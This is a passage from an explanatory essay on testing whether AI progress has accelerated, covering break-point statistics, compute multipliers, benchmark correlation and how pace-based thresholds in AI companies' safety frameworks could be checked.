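Jaffe and Sherburn looked for an acceleration with a Chow test, which tests whether separate lines before and after some date fit much better than one line. They did not choose the date in advance, so the test needed a higher threshold than usual. A bootstrap can provide that threshold by repeating the whole search on resampled data.

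The test put the break at 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The bootstrap probability of such a result without a break was below 0.001. The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before that date and every 3.0 months after it. The 95% intervals, 6.6 to 54 months and 1.7 to 5.0 months, don't overlap. The interval for the recent pace allows for uncertainty about the date of the break, because the search was repeated in every resample.

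However, a second measure from the same runs shows no clear break. It compares the quality of the model's final result with the expert's, regardless of how much computing time the model used. This relative quality doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, and the test for a break gave a probability of 0.12. Models have become much quicker at reaching an expert's score, while their final results have improved at a steady pace.

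An analyst who reported only the first measure would describe a dramatic acceleration that does not appear in the second. A joint chart would show this disagreement as a growing gap between speed and final quality, and the conditional terms of the Mason–Tracy–Young decomposition would measure how unusual the speed was given the quality.

The compute multiplier's relation to the ECI also changed. Before the break, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index, and afterwards with every 4.6. At 14 index points a year, that is a doubling every 13.5 months before the break and every 3.9 months after it. The index therefore shows almost none of the acceleration in research skill. A chart of the index alone would not have signalled in December 2025, but a chart of the compute multiplier given the index should have detected the change if its baseline had been long enough.

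Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released over three years and fitted the trend to 17 of them. The errors in the models' multipliers are linked because the models worked on the same eight tasks (two models refused one of them), and multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's multiplier. That is reasonable, since an unusually easy task raises every model's multiplier but has less effect on the slope. It would affect the slope more if it suited only the newest models.

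### When the measurements share a fault

A joint alarm seems less trustworthy because the index and the horizon are related measurements. They overlap in software tasks, and both rely on scoring by a program and on statistical models that infer a system's ability from its successes and failures. Epoch AI makes a similar point about its own results, noting that the three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

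If developers started training more intensively for tasks of this kind, the index and the horizon would both rise above trend. The chart would correctly signal a change, but a reader could mistake better performance on checkable tasks for faster general progress. A scoring fault that favoured recent models would look the same on the chart.

Costa found a related problem in the evidence as a whole. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's horizon programme. Costa argues that these aren't 52 independent confirmations, because shared tasks, procedures and modelling choices can push them all in the same direction.

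T-squared gives low weight to a joint rise in correlated series, which offers some protection against shared error, but only against the kinds already present in the baseline. No choice of limit can solve this. Adding a series from a different kind of measurement, such as the length of real research tasks, would help more.

### What the thresholds of AI companies require

Whether AI progress has accelerated is a practical question for the companies that develop it. Jaffe and Sherburn note that frontier safety frameworks treat automated AI research as an important capability to track, and cite those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the thresholds in such frameworks refer to the pace of progress itself:

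- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. One way to reach it is for a generational improvement in models to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and for this pace to last several months.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2025, which the company rewrote in February 2026, had a threshold at two years' worth of average progress in one year. The standard was the growth in effective training compute between 2018 and 2024.
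- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 refers to progress substantially faster than historical rates, but gives no figure.

Detecting changes of this size does not require a sensitive chart. If the ECI's growth doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, its residual would gain 3.5 points every quarter, almost three times the standard deviation found for reasoning models. A one-sided chart of the ECI alone would on average exceed a limit of 2.58 within one quarter. In Epoch AI's own simulation, a doubled pace also showed up after about three months. A fivefold pace would add about 12 standard deviations a quarter. A joint chart would not detect either change much sooner, but it could show whether the horizon had accelerated as well.

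Uncertainty in an estimated pace matters more when the estimate is near a threshold. In November 2026 METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval excludes an unchanged pace, so this is good evidence of an acceleration. But it includes values both below and above 2, so we can't tell from it whether the pace had doubled. A second series could narrow the interval only if its errors were largely independent of the first's.

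The earlier pace also depends on where the baseline begins. Epoch AI gives 14 index points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Compared with the rate of 6, the pace had more than doubled before 2026 began, but it had hardly changed compared with the rate of 14. The eight baseline models above give 11.4 points a year when one line is fitted to all of them, 18.2 without GPT-4 and 15.4 for the reasoning models alone. A pace of 28 points a year would be 2.5, 1.5 or 1.8 times the earlier one, so the choice of baseline could determine whether a company crosses a doubling threshold, even if everyone agreed about current progress. A doubling threshold needs a fixed reference period and a fixed edition of the index before anyone tests for a break.
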